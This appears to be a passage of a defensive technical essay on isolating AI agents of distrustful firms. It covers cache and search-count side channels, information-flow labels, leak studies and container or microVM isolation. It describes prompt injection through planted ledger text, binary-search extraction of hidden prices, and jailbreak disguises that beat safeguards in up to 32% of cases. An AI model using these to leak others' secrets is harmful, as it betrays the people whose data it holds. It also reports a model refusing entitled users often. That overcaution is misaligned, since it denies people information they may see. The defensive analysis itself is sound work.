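Acme and Bolt might instead use a commercial provider's model, with the daemon forwarding their requests. The provider keeps its customers' caches separate, but if the daemon uses one account for both firms, the provider treats them as one customer. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic.

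They used two test customers, Alice and Bob. Alice sent a long random text, Bob sent the same text, Alice sent it again, and Bob sent an unrelated text. After each request, the provider reported how many tokens it had taken from its cache. With OpenAI, all five gateways produced the counts 0, 1408, 1408 and 0. The second count shows that Bob's request reused results from Alice's, and the last shows that the provider did not report reuse for every text. All five gateways also leaked with Anthropic. The information was in the ordinary usage report, much like Lampson's bill, so Bob did not have to time anything.

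None of the five gateways assigned each customer a separate provider account by default. On OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, Bob's account could read Alice's cache entries in all five trials that used the gateway's own provider account, and in none of the five trials where each customer supplied a separate provider account.

This test only lets Bob confirm a text that he already has. Recovering unknown text is harder. On one commercial gateway, Sun and colleagues recovered eight unknown words in a row from a prompt of their own, but they had limited the choice to four words at each position. The experiment took 258 requests to find the right sequence among 4⁸ = 65,536. With 2,048 possible words at each position, the same method would need 98,370 requests. That larger number gives Acme little reassurance, because a price has fewer plausible values than ordinary text. However, the attack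 needs a usage report that is exact to one token, and some services report usage only in blocks of 128 tokens.

If every customer gets a separate cache, agents can no longer share the long public instructions that many prompts start with. When Sun and colleagues modelled the cost with 5,713 requests, complete separation made it 2.29 to 3.14 times as high, while sharing only the public instructions raised it by 1.7% to 2.5%. The operator must correctly decide what is public and must not place the boundary inside a block that the cache reuses as a whole.

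A gateway can also attach a label to each request, computed from the customer's verified identity and a secret key. With an actual OpenAI model, this reduced cache reuse between customers from all three trials to none, and each customer could still reuse its own entries. But OpenAI documents the field that carries the label as a way to group requests, not as a security barrier. Operators who run their own models have a stronger option in the model server vLLM, which has a request field, cache_salt, for separating caches. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) dates this field to version 0.9.

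Other defences keep some sharing between customers. *CachePrune* (2026) allows reuse of the non-sensitive parts of a prompt and tries to prevent attackers from recovering the tokens it identifies as sensitive. Sun and colleagues point out that such defences depend on how well they detect sensitive tokens. If a detector treats "50" as an ordinary number, Acme's limit stays exposed.

A shared cache can also lead to wrong answers. *HijackKV* (2026) studies attacks that exploit cache reuse to change a model's output for another user. The simplest remedy for two firms with secrets from each other is to use separate provider accounts, which is practical with so few firms.

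### Refusals and search results

An error message can reveal a secret. For example, if the daemon sends Bolt's agent the message "This exceeds Acme's maximum of €50", Bolt learns Acme's limit. Less obviously, if the daemon answers Bolt's requests with "not permitted" when a record exists and "not found" when it doesn't, Bolt can discover which records Acme has.

OBPE returns only a general failure for a denied call and a pending status for a held one, without the rule's name or the reason. This makes honest mistakes harder to fix, because Acme's agent may keep retrying a call that can never succeed. The daemon could give Acme the full reason in a private log and still send Bolt's agent the general message.

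Successful answers can leak information too. In one trial by Millstone and colleagues, the proxy hid email addresses from the agent but let it search on them. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. The proxy never returned an address, but the agent learned parts of both from the number of matches.

The automatic measure of failure did not count this as a leak because no protected value appeared. One of the two language models that judged the answers did count it as a leak. The other classified it only as revealing the existence or type of protected data.

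The same method would reveal a price. Suppose Bolt's agent can't see the maximum price in Acme's purchase request but can search for requests by that field. It searches for requests with a maximum above €32. If Acme's request appears, it tries €48 next, and if not, €16, halving the range each time. Six searches are enough to find any whole-euro maximum from €1 to €64, because 2⁶ = 64.

Noninterference would require all of Bolt's answers to be the same whether Acme's limit were €50 or €47, unless Acme chose to reveal it.

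Banning every search on hidden fields would go too far, because the owner's own rules sometimes need to search those fields. For example, Acme might let Bolt see only requests whose hidden budget code marks them as open to outside suppliers. Millstone and colleagues say the proxy would need to distinguish conditions the policy sets from those the agent chooses. They also suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups, and limiting how many related searches an agent may make, but they tested none of these. Rounding would not help much to protect a single price in a single request, and it is safer to prevent Bolt's agent from choosing any conditions on that field.

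An honest agent can also mistake a filtered list for a complete one. A warning that results are missing would prevent this, but it would also reveal that protected records exist.

### Logs and learned rules

If the daemon writes one log for all callers, Bolt may learn how many calls the others make, even when it can read only its own entries. If two of Bolt's calls in a row have the record numbers 1,041 and 1,058, other callers made 16 calls in between. Bolt could also flood the log until the disk is full, and the daemon must then either stop working or stop keeping records.

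Separate logs with their own numbering and storage limits solve this, and Millstone and colleagues recommend keeping tenants' audit records apart. In a dispute, however, separate logs may not show whether Acme withdrew an offer before Bolt accepted it if the two happened close together. The firms could keep a small joint log for the offers they exchange and leave everything else in their private logs.

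Some guards might also adjust their rules as they run, such as by learning which messages look suspicious. If both firms' calls train the same rules, Bolt could send many bad messages that resemble Acme's usual orders, and the daemon might start to block the real ones. Bolt could also try small variations of a message to find out what the daemon had learned from Acme. Training separate rules for each firm prevents both problems, but then the daemon can't use what it learns from an attack on Acme to protect Bolt. Alternatively, a person could review each new rule before it applies to both firms, but the review takes time and the rule may still contain a secret.

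### Why checking across firms conflicts with noninterference

The strongest reason to share a guard was that some harm can be seen only when one guard follows several agents. When those agents belong to different firms, following them together conflicts directly with noninterference.

In the earlier example, a shared guard blocked a message from Bolt's agent because it contained Acme's limit. If Acme's agent had never read the limit, the message would have gone through. Removing Acme's action from the history therefore changes the result for Bolt, which the formula forbids. Better detection can't resolve this, because the refusal itself reveals information. Bolt could learn the limit by sending messages with different numbers and seeing which ones the daemon blocks.

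The daemon could allow the message and alert only Acme or the operator. Bolt would learn nothing from the daemon's answer, but the message would already have gone out. If the operator reacted by suspending Bolt's agent, Bolt would learn something from the suspension.

A better design has the daemon check each firm's outgoing messages against that firm's own history. The daemon could then stop Acme's agent from sending the €50 limit to Bolt, and only Acme would see the refusal. All of Acme's agents can share one memory, so this design keeps much of the benefit of a memory that covers several agents. But this check can't stop Bolt from passing on a secret that has already leaked.

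A record of who has read what can also let one firm disrupt another. After an alert, Airlock by default pauses every task that faulty data has reached. It treats a task as having used every input it received, unless the task declares which ones it used. Bolt could therefore send Acme's agent a document that is sure to cause an alert later, and the daemon would pause Acme's work. This is an inference from the design, which Zhan and colleagues did not build to resist agents that try to evade or exploit it.

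The smart-home test shows that such a pause can lose correct answers even without an attacker. When the alert came before the assistant had read the faulty schedule, rejecting the schedule preserved all 45 of the assistant's correct answers per run, while Airlock's default response preserved nine. Airlock kept the unrelated automation agent working, so the damage stayed within one branch. A daemon for Acme and Bolt would need to separate the firms at least that well. It would also need a rule that an alert about one firm's data can stop the other firm only from using that data.

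### When the daemon can't keep up

Sometimes the daemon can't finish a check because it has run out of memory, a rule file is damaged or the language model doesn't respond. A guard that fails open lets the call through, so Bolt could get around a rule by overloading the component that enforces it. A guard that fails closed refuses the call, as OBPE does if it can't identify the agent, load the policies or evaluate them. OBPE also denies a call on hold if nobody decides in time.

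Failing closed protects Acme's secrets and money, but it also lets anyone who can break the check stop the work that depends on it, even by accident. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, lists attacks that exhaust servers and models, but also agents that get stuck in a loop and keep calling the same tools. If Bolt's agent did this on a shared daemon without separate limits, it could use up the resources that Acme's agent needs.

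The daemon should therefore fail closed only for the firm whose check has failed. A mistake in Bolt's rule file should block Bolt's calls but not Acme's. This requires the daemon to load the two firms' rules separately. If it loads them as one bundle and rejects the bundle when any part is wrong, Bolt's mistake blocks both firms' calls.

Sun and colleagues tested this kind of separation. They gave each of two customers a separate credential on all five gateways, then made every request with the second customer's credential fail. The first customer could still work, while the second got errors, and no gateway switched to the first customer's credential. The test used a local stand-in for the model provider, so it checked only the gateways' routing, not a provider's behaviour.

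Gateways don't necessarily behave this way by default, because their makers also want requests to succeed. When a request fails on NewAPI, one of the five, the gateway retries it with lower-priority credentials. If an operator has used priorities to keep Acme and Bolt apart, a brief fault could send Bolt's request through Acme's account. Sun and colleagues' stricter rule never falls back to a weaker separation, but it reduces availability somewhat. In a simulation of 50,000 request sequences with many kinds of failure, 8,389 (about a sixth) ended in a refusal. This share is not a forecast, because real systems fail less often.

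Limits on each firm's memory, processor time and open connections would contain most overloads but not a crash, since both firms depend on the same process. If Bolt finds a malformed request that crashes the daemon, Acme's agent can do nothing until the daemon restarts, and Bolt can then send the request again.

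## Can the daemon let distrustful agents exchange data safely?

Complete separation would hide Acme's €50 limit from Bolt, but it would also hide Acme's offers, so the firms could never trade. Permissions alone can't solve this, because an agent that may both read the limit and write to Bolt can leak the limit. Muruaga's scheme could forbid any agent from doing both, but then the agent that negotiates with Bolt couldn't know how much Acme is willing to pay.

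### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything computed from it. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, summarises the classical approach as giving every value a security class and letting information flow only where the ordering of the classes permits it.

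Let *L*(*x*) be the label of *x*, and let ⊑ mean "is no more restrictive than". Data may flow from *x* to *y* only if *L*(*x*) ⊑ *L*(*y*). If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

*L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*) ⊔ *L*(*y*),

where ⊔ is the join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both inputs. A lattice is a set of labels in which every pair has a join and a meet.

The simplest useful lattice has two labels, public and secret. Acme and Bolt need more, so suppose each label is the set of firms that may read the data. Acme's price limit is labelled {Acme}, Bolt's production cost {Bolt}, and a catalogue {Acme, Bolt}. The join keeps only the readers that both labels allow, so a note based on the limit and the catalogue is labelled {Acme}. If a neutral program compared Acme's limit with Bolt's cost to see whether a deal was possible, its answer would be labelled with the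 empty set, and neither firm could read it until both agreed to release it.

A single scale of trust would not work here. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives every party and every piece of data one number, and a party can't read data rated more trusted than itself. Hiding Acme's limit from Bolt would require ranking Acme above Bolt, but hiding Bolt's cost from Acme would require the reverse.

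A lattice determines where data may go, but the firms also need a rule for who may make exceptions. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed one in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997). Each label names the data's owners and the readers each owner allows. A reader needs permission from every owner, and an owner can relax only its own list. The firms must still trust the daemon to enforce the labels, but they don't need a common administrator to decide which of their secrets to release.

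### How Acme releases an offer

Suppose Bolt quotes €48 a valve and lets only Acme and itself read the quote. Acme's agent uses the quote and the price limit to work out an offer of €42.

| Data | Readers Acme allows | Readers Bolt allows | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's price limit | Acme | (not an owner) | Acme |
| Bolt's quote | (not an owner) | Acme, Bolt | Acme, Bolt |
| Draft offer of €42 | Acme | Acme, Bolt | Acme |
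| The offer after Acme releases it | Acme, Bolt | Acme, Bolt | Acme, Bolt |

The draft inherits Acme's restriction even though the number 50 appears nowhere in it. The daemon must refuse to deliver the draft until a step with Acme's authority adds Bolt to Acme's list. Bolt's agent can't make that change itself. Bolt's restriction also stays on the offer, so Acme can't forward it to Crane without Bolt's consent.

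Acme shouldn't give the language model the authority to release data, because planted text could cause it to release anything. It would be safer to use a short program that accepts only an item, a quantity and a price, rejects prices above €50 and has no field for free text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers agents working across organisations, includes fixed formats like this among its controls.

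Silverlock combines a fixed format with a "Trust Ratchet". Before an agent receives protected data, the harness removes permissions it could use to leak that data. The harness withholds the data until every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the change, and the agent can't regain those permissions during the task. In his example, a finance agent reads a protected report and then finds planted instructions in a ledger to attach the account history to a support case. The agent could open support cases when it started, but now it can only read two ledgers and post a summary in a fixed format to one channel. Acme's daemon could similarly withhold the €50 limit until the agent had lost web and email access and could only use the offer form.

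Checking the content of each message is more flexible but gives less certain protection. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the person whose data is at stake can mark recipients as trusted or untrusted. Trusted recipients may receive anything, untrusted ones receive nothing, and a content checker examines messages to everyone else. Acme couldn't mark Bolt as trusted without letting every secret through, so its protection would depend on the checker.

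Even a form with only three fields can reveal the limit. If Acme's agent always opens at 84% of its limit and Bolt works this out, Bolt can divide the €42 offer by 0.84 and get €50. A manipulated agent could also just offer €50. The labels ensure that Acme authorised the release, but they don't measure how much the released number reveals. Acme could have the release program base the opening price on public market prices instead, and cap the number of offers the agent may make.

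### Why labels spread through a language model

In an ordinary program, a developer can often trace which inputs affect an output. The line that adds up delivery costs, for example, may never use the price limit. A language model produces each word from everything in its context, and nobody can reliably determine which parts affected the result. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), designers can currently only assume that the output carries all the input's labels. Once Acme's agent has read the price limit, even an email asking when Bolt's warehouse opens carries Acme's label, so the agent can send very little unless Acme authorises every such message.

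FIDES, one of the systems that *SPA* describes, keeps a label for the model's whole context and checks every tool call against it. The label covers secrecy and integrity, meaning how far the system can rely on the data. After Acme's agent reads a message from Bolt, the daemon can treat the context as untrusted and refuse to let the agent change Acme's list of approved suppliers. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that a label for the whole context can quickly become too restrictive.

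In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread without a language model. They generated tasks made of interdependent tool calls, divided the calls among agents and marked some calls as sources of secret data. An agent that received a secret was labeled secret for the rest of the task. They then measured the share of calls that introduced a secret or ran in an agent already labeled secret, since a guard might have to block these.

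When the simulation had five agents and four secret sources among 20 calls, passing everything through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points compared with direct connections. Adding agents or giving the secret tools to only a few of them reduced the share. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and no arrangement tested stopped the spread. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels safely. The simulation assumed the worst about every exposure, so its percentages are not forecasts for real agents. It does support giving Acme's price limit to one agent and its delivery bookings to another. A daemon would presumably not collect labels as the simulated central agent did if it forwarded messages without putting them in a model's context and stored each message's label separately.

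Another remedy is to keep secrets away from the model that plans the work. In the Dual LLM pattern, one model chooses the steps while a quarantined model handles the risky content. CaMeL, which uses this pattern, also records where each value came from and which principals may receive it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes placeholders that stand in for secrets while the agent works. A trusted program inserts the real value only when the message leaves.

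*APPA* (2026) lets an agent start a temporary branch that reads restricted data and returns only a result in a fixed format. The main agent's context and label do not change. In the paper's tests, utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded episodes. Acme could use such a branch to answer "Is €48 within our limit?" with yes or no, so the main agent would learn only one fact about the limit. Acme would also have to restrict the number of questions, because repeated questions can reveal the exact limit.

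### One agent for Alice and Bob

The hardest version of this problem is what Silverlock calls "multiplayer access control" in his Cloudflare paper of August 2026. In his example, Alice is allowed to see revenue data and Bob is not. If one agent serves both, its answer to Bob may depend on something it read for Alice.

Silverlock considers three approaches:

| Approach | If Alice asks about revenue | If Bob asks about revenue | Main difficulty |
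|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work for each person | The agent uses the revenue data | The agent has no revenue data | Alice and Bob lose the shared context that made one agent useful |
| Only what both may see | The agent can't use the revenue data | The agent can't use the revenue data | Alice loses access that she is entitled to |
| A label on each item | The agent uses the revenue data | The system withholds the data and anything based on it | Somebody has to label the model's new sentences correctly |

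Labels would preserve the most useful work, but the system would need to check them both before data enters the context and before an answer leaves. Saved answers need labels too, so that Bob doesn't receive one computed for Alice. Existing standards can record who delegated a task to whom, but none that Silverlock examines carries permissions for individual items through retrieval, the model's context, the generated text and the cache.

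Cloudflare sells network and computing services, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation to enforce rules on a programmable network platform. Silverlock's doubt that anyone can build a complete solution today is easier to believe, because Cloudflare would benefit from claiming the opposite.

Working separately suits Acme and Bolt because they are bargaining against each other over the price and have little context to share. A neutral agent negotiating for both firms could not work this way, because it would need both firms' secrets to propose a fair price.

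### How often models reveal what they know

If models could reliably decide what to tell whom, the firms would need less machinery. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on this. In one scenario, the model controlled access to confidential information, such as a salary database, and had a list of the people allowed to see it. Simulated users questioned the model for up to ten rounds. Some falsely claimed to have permission, pressured the model or asked it to play a role.

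The researchers scored each model out of 100 for privacy (keeping information from unauthorised users) and for utility (helping authorised ones). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, because it often failed to give people information they were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem, with 77.3 for privacy and 97.5 for utility. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best combined result, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility.

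Privacy scores often fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and a negotiation can easily last ten rounds. In a closer analysis of 215 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 98.6 in its first answer to 77.8 in its last, so a single test question would have overstated how well it kept secrets.

Yang and colleagues also reran the conversations of four models with only one user speaking, and all four became more helpful to authorised users. But GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing in a group, leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less. The confidential information was still in the model's context in these tests, so separate conversations protect Acme only if Bolt's conversation doesn't contain Acme's secrets.

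Serving several people also made the work itself harder. In a scheduling scenario, the four models' success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher when one organiser spoke for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints. The users in both scenarios were simulated, so the exact rates may differ in a real company.

Models can also leak when nobody is attacking them. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 office scenarios in which an agent had to gather information from simulated emails, chats, calendars and meetings and then send a message. Each scenario contained four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should not pass on. Depending on the model, between 15.8% and 50.9% of messages contained at least one forbidden fact. The worst model, Grok-3, disclosed 26.7% of all forbidden facts. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest share of messages with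 a forbidden fact, but passed on only 53.1% of the facts that recipients needed.

The agents were generally more careful with people outside the company, though violation rates there still ranged from 8.3% to 45.8%. Fu and colleagues suggest that models roughly recognize such boundaries but misjudge which facts are appropriate to share with each recipient. One of their examples is revealing a walk-away price during a negotiation, which is what Acme fears.

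Better instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of needed facts that GPT-5 passed on from 93.0% to 81.0%. When users listed useful sources without first removing sensitive ones, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and a language model judged the messages, agreeing with human judges 83% to 91% of the time. Newer models may do better, but Yang and colleagues included models from 2026 in their tests and still found either leaks or excessive refusals in most cases.

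### Filtering before the model reads

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, got much better results by deciding what the model could read. They studied retrieval, in which a system searches a document collection and adds the best matches to the model's context. Ordinary search ranks documents by relevance, so Bolt's question about valve prices could return Acme's confidential price list simply because it is the best match. Their system returns a document *d* to user *u* for query *q* only if

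relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where *θ* is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy.

The researchers gave three invented departments 100 documents each and ran 300 queries in which one department asked for another's documents. None of these queries returned forbidden material with the access check on, compared with 98% to 100% without it. The system also blocked all 90 queries containing planted instructions, 62% to 80% of which returned forbidden material without the check. The high failure rates are unsurprising, since the unprotected version never checked permissions. The protected version's results are more useful because they did not depend on the model recognising an attack.

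The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while a model's answer took several seconds. A check in the user's own program also prevented every leak in the test, but a hostile user could remove it. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend running both the check and the agent's tool calls on the server.

Filtering is easier than controlling what a model later says because it compares two recorded facts, who owns the document and who is asking for it. An output check would have to recognise the secret in a paraphrase, a total or an offer of €42. The filter also works if the model may leak anything in its context, as Arceo and Narsing assume, because the model can't repeat a document it never received.

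Their guarantee depends on correct ownership records and on an honest server and operator, and it excludes side channels. They also work for Red Hat and tested an open-source system, OGX, that implements their design. If the database finds the best matches first and removes forbidden ones afterwards, other tenants' documents can fill nearly every place in the results. In a test with five places, the share of relevant documents that the system found fell from 100% in a collection of 100 text passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Bolt could also infer from an unusually short list of results that Acme has documents on the same subject, though the researchers don't test for this side channel. Filtering during the search solves the quality problem and should close most of this channel.

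Filtering can keep Bolt's agent from reading Acme's files, but Acme's own agent must know Acme's limit to negotiate and could reveal it. Acme therefore still needs a controlled release step for what its agent sends.

### Tracking data through several agents

A secret can also pass through several agents before it leaves, as in the payroll example. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for such chains, which is separate from the similarly named one by Li and Zou's group.

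SafeFlow first uses a language model to label the risks in a request, such as reading sensitive data or sending something outside. It then builds a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls, and copies the labels along the connections. Reversible steps can run immediately. SafeFlow holds irreversible steps, such as sending an email, until it has checked the whole path that led to them. It releases them only if the task requires them and their target is authorised. In the payroll example, it should connect the sales agent's message with the salaries that the accounting agent read.

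Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker can send malicious requests and plant text, but can't change the models or the system's code, or control the host. With protection, the average share of successful attacks fell from 69.3% to 12.7% across four sets of tests, which covered planted instructions, misuse of tools, risky code and harmful web tasks. When the researchers disguised the requests with known methods for getting past a model's safeguards, 19.1% to 32.3% succeeded. The agents completed 88.9% to 92.4% of harmless tasks with protection, compared with 93.6% to 96.5% without it.

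An attack success rate of one in eight is too high for Acme if Bolt can keep trying. Much of the uncertainty comes from the language model that assigns the labels and interprets each step, because the later rules can't act on a risk the model misses. Palumbo and colleagues leave the final decision to a monitor that applies fixed rules and queries a graph of where each action's data came from. In their example, the monitor blocks an outgoing email because the graph connects it to restricted data. The monitor's decisions depend on the graph being accurate, so the system still has to assume that a model's output depends on everything in its context.

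SafeFlow's labels also identify the kind of risk, not who owns the data. Acme's price limit and Bolt's production cost would both be labeled sensitive, but the label would not show which firm could release each one. A shared daemon would have to add owners to the labels, as Myers and Liskov do, and let only the owner release its data. It would also have to limit which parts of the graph each firm can see, because Bolt could learn a good deal about Acme's position from a record showing that the €42 offer came from a file called "maximum price" and two rival quotes.

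## When should each party have its own guard, and what does that cost?

Labels, separate limits and separate logins protect Acme only while the daemon runs its own code correctly. Suppose a programming error lets Bolt's agent send a malformed request that makes the daemon run Bolt's instructions. Bolt then gets everything the daemon has:

- It can use the credentials. Bolt can place orders as Acme, or as any other customer whose login is in the daemon's memory, until somebody cancels those logins.
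- It can read and change the rules. A rule that rejects offers above €50 contains the very limit it protects.
- It can read the logs and rewrite them. Chaining the records with hashes doesn't prevent this, because Bolt now controls the program that computes the hashes and can rebuild the chain. Acme would notice only if somebody had kept a recent hash elsewhere.

If each firm had its own guard, the same error would expose only Bolt's own secrets to Bolt. Acme's guard would probably have the error too, since both firms might well run the same software, but Bolt's agent couldn't exploit it because it would have no connection to that guard.

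Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* describes how its author loaded 14 secrets into a single OpenClaw gateway that served 15 agents, so that agents for work could see the token for a personal Telegram bot. The post reports no theft, and all the secrets belonged to one person. On a platform with 15 customers, one successful attack on the same setup could expose every customer's logins.

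Agents must also not be able to change their guard's configuration. Two advisories, OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) and the later *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), describe flaws, both now fixed, that let a manipulated agent change settings reserved for the operator.

### One cell for each tenant

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* explains how to give each tenant a separate Gateway. It calls each complete copy of the system a cell and describes Fleet, an experimental tool that creates and manages cells on one host.

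Acme's cell has its own Gateway process in its own container, with its own stored conversations, credentials, workspace, chat accounts and access token. If Bolt's agent searches its sessions for "valve", it finds only Bolt's sessions, because Acme's files aren't in Bolt's container. Fleet keeps the keys that encrypt Acme's login details in a different folder from the rest of Acme's data, so somebody who copies only the main folder doesn't get the keys.

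Each cell also gets a private network, so cells cannot contact each other directly, and Fleet provides no other path between them. Acme's and Bolt's agents would therefore have to trade through an outside service, such as the ordering platform. Each cell can still connect to the internet, so the private network would not stop a manipulated agent from revealing Acme's €50 limit to a stranger.

By default, OpenClaw limits each cell to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes. If Bolt's agent gets stuck in a loop, it hits Bolt's limits without using up Acme's allowance. Fleet upgrades one cell at a time and restores the old container if the new one doesn't respond within about a minute, so an operator could try a new version on a test cell before moving Acme to it.

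The tenants still share the host's kernel, its hardware and the Docker or Podman software that starts the containers. By default, all cells also use the same OpenClaw image, the package each container starts from, so a faulty release could reach every tenant.

They also share the operator. OpenClaw states that every tenant trusts the operator and the host, and that protection against a compromised host is a "non-goal". An administrator can read a cell's files and its access token, enter the container or replace the image. If Acme ran the host, Bolt's separate cell would not hide Bolt's production cost from Acme.

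A cell also does not separate Acme's guard from Acme's own agent. The agent's commands presumably run in the Gateway's container unless the operator adds a sandbox.

### From containers to separate machines

OpenClaw arranges the available barriers as a ladder with three rungs, and tells operators to choose by the kind of tenants they host.

The lowest level of isolation is the hardened container that Fleet sets up. Fleet removes all the special rights that Linux can grant to a process and stops processes from gaining new ones. OpenClaw recommends this setup for tenants who trust the operator and the host. Its weakness is that the containers share a kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

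The middle option puts a layer between the tenant and the host's kernel. gVisor runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program, which handles most requests that the container would otherwise send to the host's kernel. Kata Containers gives each container a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A microVM does much the same with a very small virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates the hardware. *Tracekit Box* uses the Firecracker monitor, partly because it lets the host choose exactly which communication channels each virtual machine gets.

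According to *SideKernel* (2026), an attacker inside a microVM would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor to reach the host, which is why many cloud providers use microVMs for untrusted code. Every party then has to trust the shared monitor. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) likewise lists flaws in the isolation software as a remaining risk.

Fleet doesn't set up this level of isolation. Its "runtime" option only chooses between Docker and Podman. An operator who wants gVisor or Kata has to configure it in Docker or Podman, and could easily think the Fleet option had already done so.

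Stronger isolation can also reduce how much tenants slow each other down, though some barriers help more than others. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program beside seven others that kept requesting memory. In ordinary containers and under gVisor, the programs competed for the same locks in the host's kernel, and performance fell. A Firecracker microVM kept its speed once it had started, because it already held the memory it needed and no longer had to request any from the host. The microVM therefore removes one way for Bolt to delay Acme and one possible side channel, but the test covered only some of the resources that tenants share.

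At the strongest level of separation, each tenant has its own virtual or physical machine with a separate administrator. OpenClaw recommends this for hostile tenants and for tenants who don't trust the same host operator. Separate virtual machines only partly solve the host operator problem, because someone still runs the physical machine underneath them.

Agents separated by strong barriers can still share other services. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) put three agents into separate gVisor sandboxes, but all three shared one chat server and one local model service. Those services ran in their own sandboxes, which limits what an intruder could do after breaking into a service, but sandboxing a chat server doesn't control which agent may read which message.

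### Where the shared trust goes

Rushby (1981) worked out the theory behind this kind of splitting in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, which objected to kernels that imposed one security policy on a whole system. His example was the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a person had to approve each message coming down. The Guard's kernel allowed only upward flow, so the Guard's builders needed privileged programs to get around it, and checking those programs took far more work than they had planned.

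Rushby proposed starting from a design in which each user has a private computer connected only to a common file server. The file server is then the only component that has to enforce rules about files, because the users' computers have no other way to reach each other. It runs one program with one purpose, so people can specify exactly what it must do and check that it does.

Separate computers cost money, so Rushby next proposed a separation kernel, which imitates them on a single processor. It gives each component its own area of the machine and provides only the communication channels that the designer chose. The kernel only has to make this arrangement indistinguishable, for every component, from running on separate computers, and it contains no security policy.

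He stated this precisely enough to prove. Let *A*(*s*) be what Acme's component perceives when the machine is in state *s*, and *B*(*s*) what Bolt's perceives. If the machine carries out an operation for Acme that takes it from *s* to *s*′, two conditions must hold:

*A*(*s*′) = *f*(*A*(*s*)) and *B*(*s*′) = *B*(*s*),

where *f* is the same operation on a machine that belongs to Acme alone. Acme gets exactly the result it would get on its own computer, and Bolt sees no change at all. Four more conditions deal with input and output devices and with how the machine chooses its next operation.

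Acme and Bolt need one channel, for offers, so they can't be completely isolated. Rushby's method checks for any other channel by removing the permitted one in the analysis. That channel is a shared object that one side writes and the other reads. The analysis replaces it with two unconnected objects, one for each side. If the components can then be proved completely isolated, the shared object was the only channel between them.

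A working example, built by a British government laboratory, took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. The designers kept it that small partly by leaving out a scheduler, so each component ran until it yielded the processor. They could accept this because all the components served one purpose. If Acme and Bolt shared such a system, Bolt's component could keep running and never let Acme's run.

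Firms that split a shared daemon still trust a common lower layer, either the kernel under two processes or the virtual machine monitor under two microVMs. The size of that layer matters because, as Klein et al. (2014) explain, nothing protects a system from faults in its kernel. Any kernel bug could therefore cause arbitrary damage, and reducing the amount of privileged code reduces exposure to bugs.

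Acme already depended on Linux when both firms used one daemon, although Linux looks like a poor choice by that measure because it has tens of millions of lines of code. Running two processes under separate accounts removes the daemon from the part both firms rely on and adds nothing to that part. Containers add Docker or Podman, which are widely tested. MicroVMs add a monitor but expose much less of the host to attack. Separate guards would make things worse if the operator replaced a small, carefully checked daemon with a large new management system that could log in to every tenant's guard.

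Rushby also described a check for the permitted channel. In an encryption device, one component had to pass message headers around the encryption unit in readable form, and the designers couldn't be sure that it would send only headers. They put a small "censor" on that path to check that everything had the form of a genuine header. This reduced hidden communication to an acceptable level but didn't eliminate it. A fixed form for offers limits hidden communication in the same way. With two guards and one such form between them, the only code written for the trading platform that both firms have to trust is the exchange program, which can be short.

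### Sharing the rules but not the checks

The parties may not need two completely separate guards. An operator can give each tenant its own guard to apply the rules and keep one shared service that distributes them.

*ADR-002* (2026) records a project's design decision for running OpenClaw on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Each tenant gets a Gateway with its own policy engine beside it, and one controller program starts, updates and removes all the Gateways. The project rejected a single shared Gateway with separate sessions because it would have needed more complicated isolation logic, and one tenant's fault or heavy load could have affected the others. The record includes no measurements to support these reasons.

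The controller remains a shared risk. If it can replace Acme's Gateway or send it new rules, so can anyone who takes over the controller. Acme could reduce this risk by having its guard accept only rules that Acme has signed. The controller could then withhold an update but could not create one that the guard would accept.

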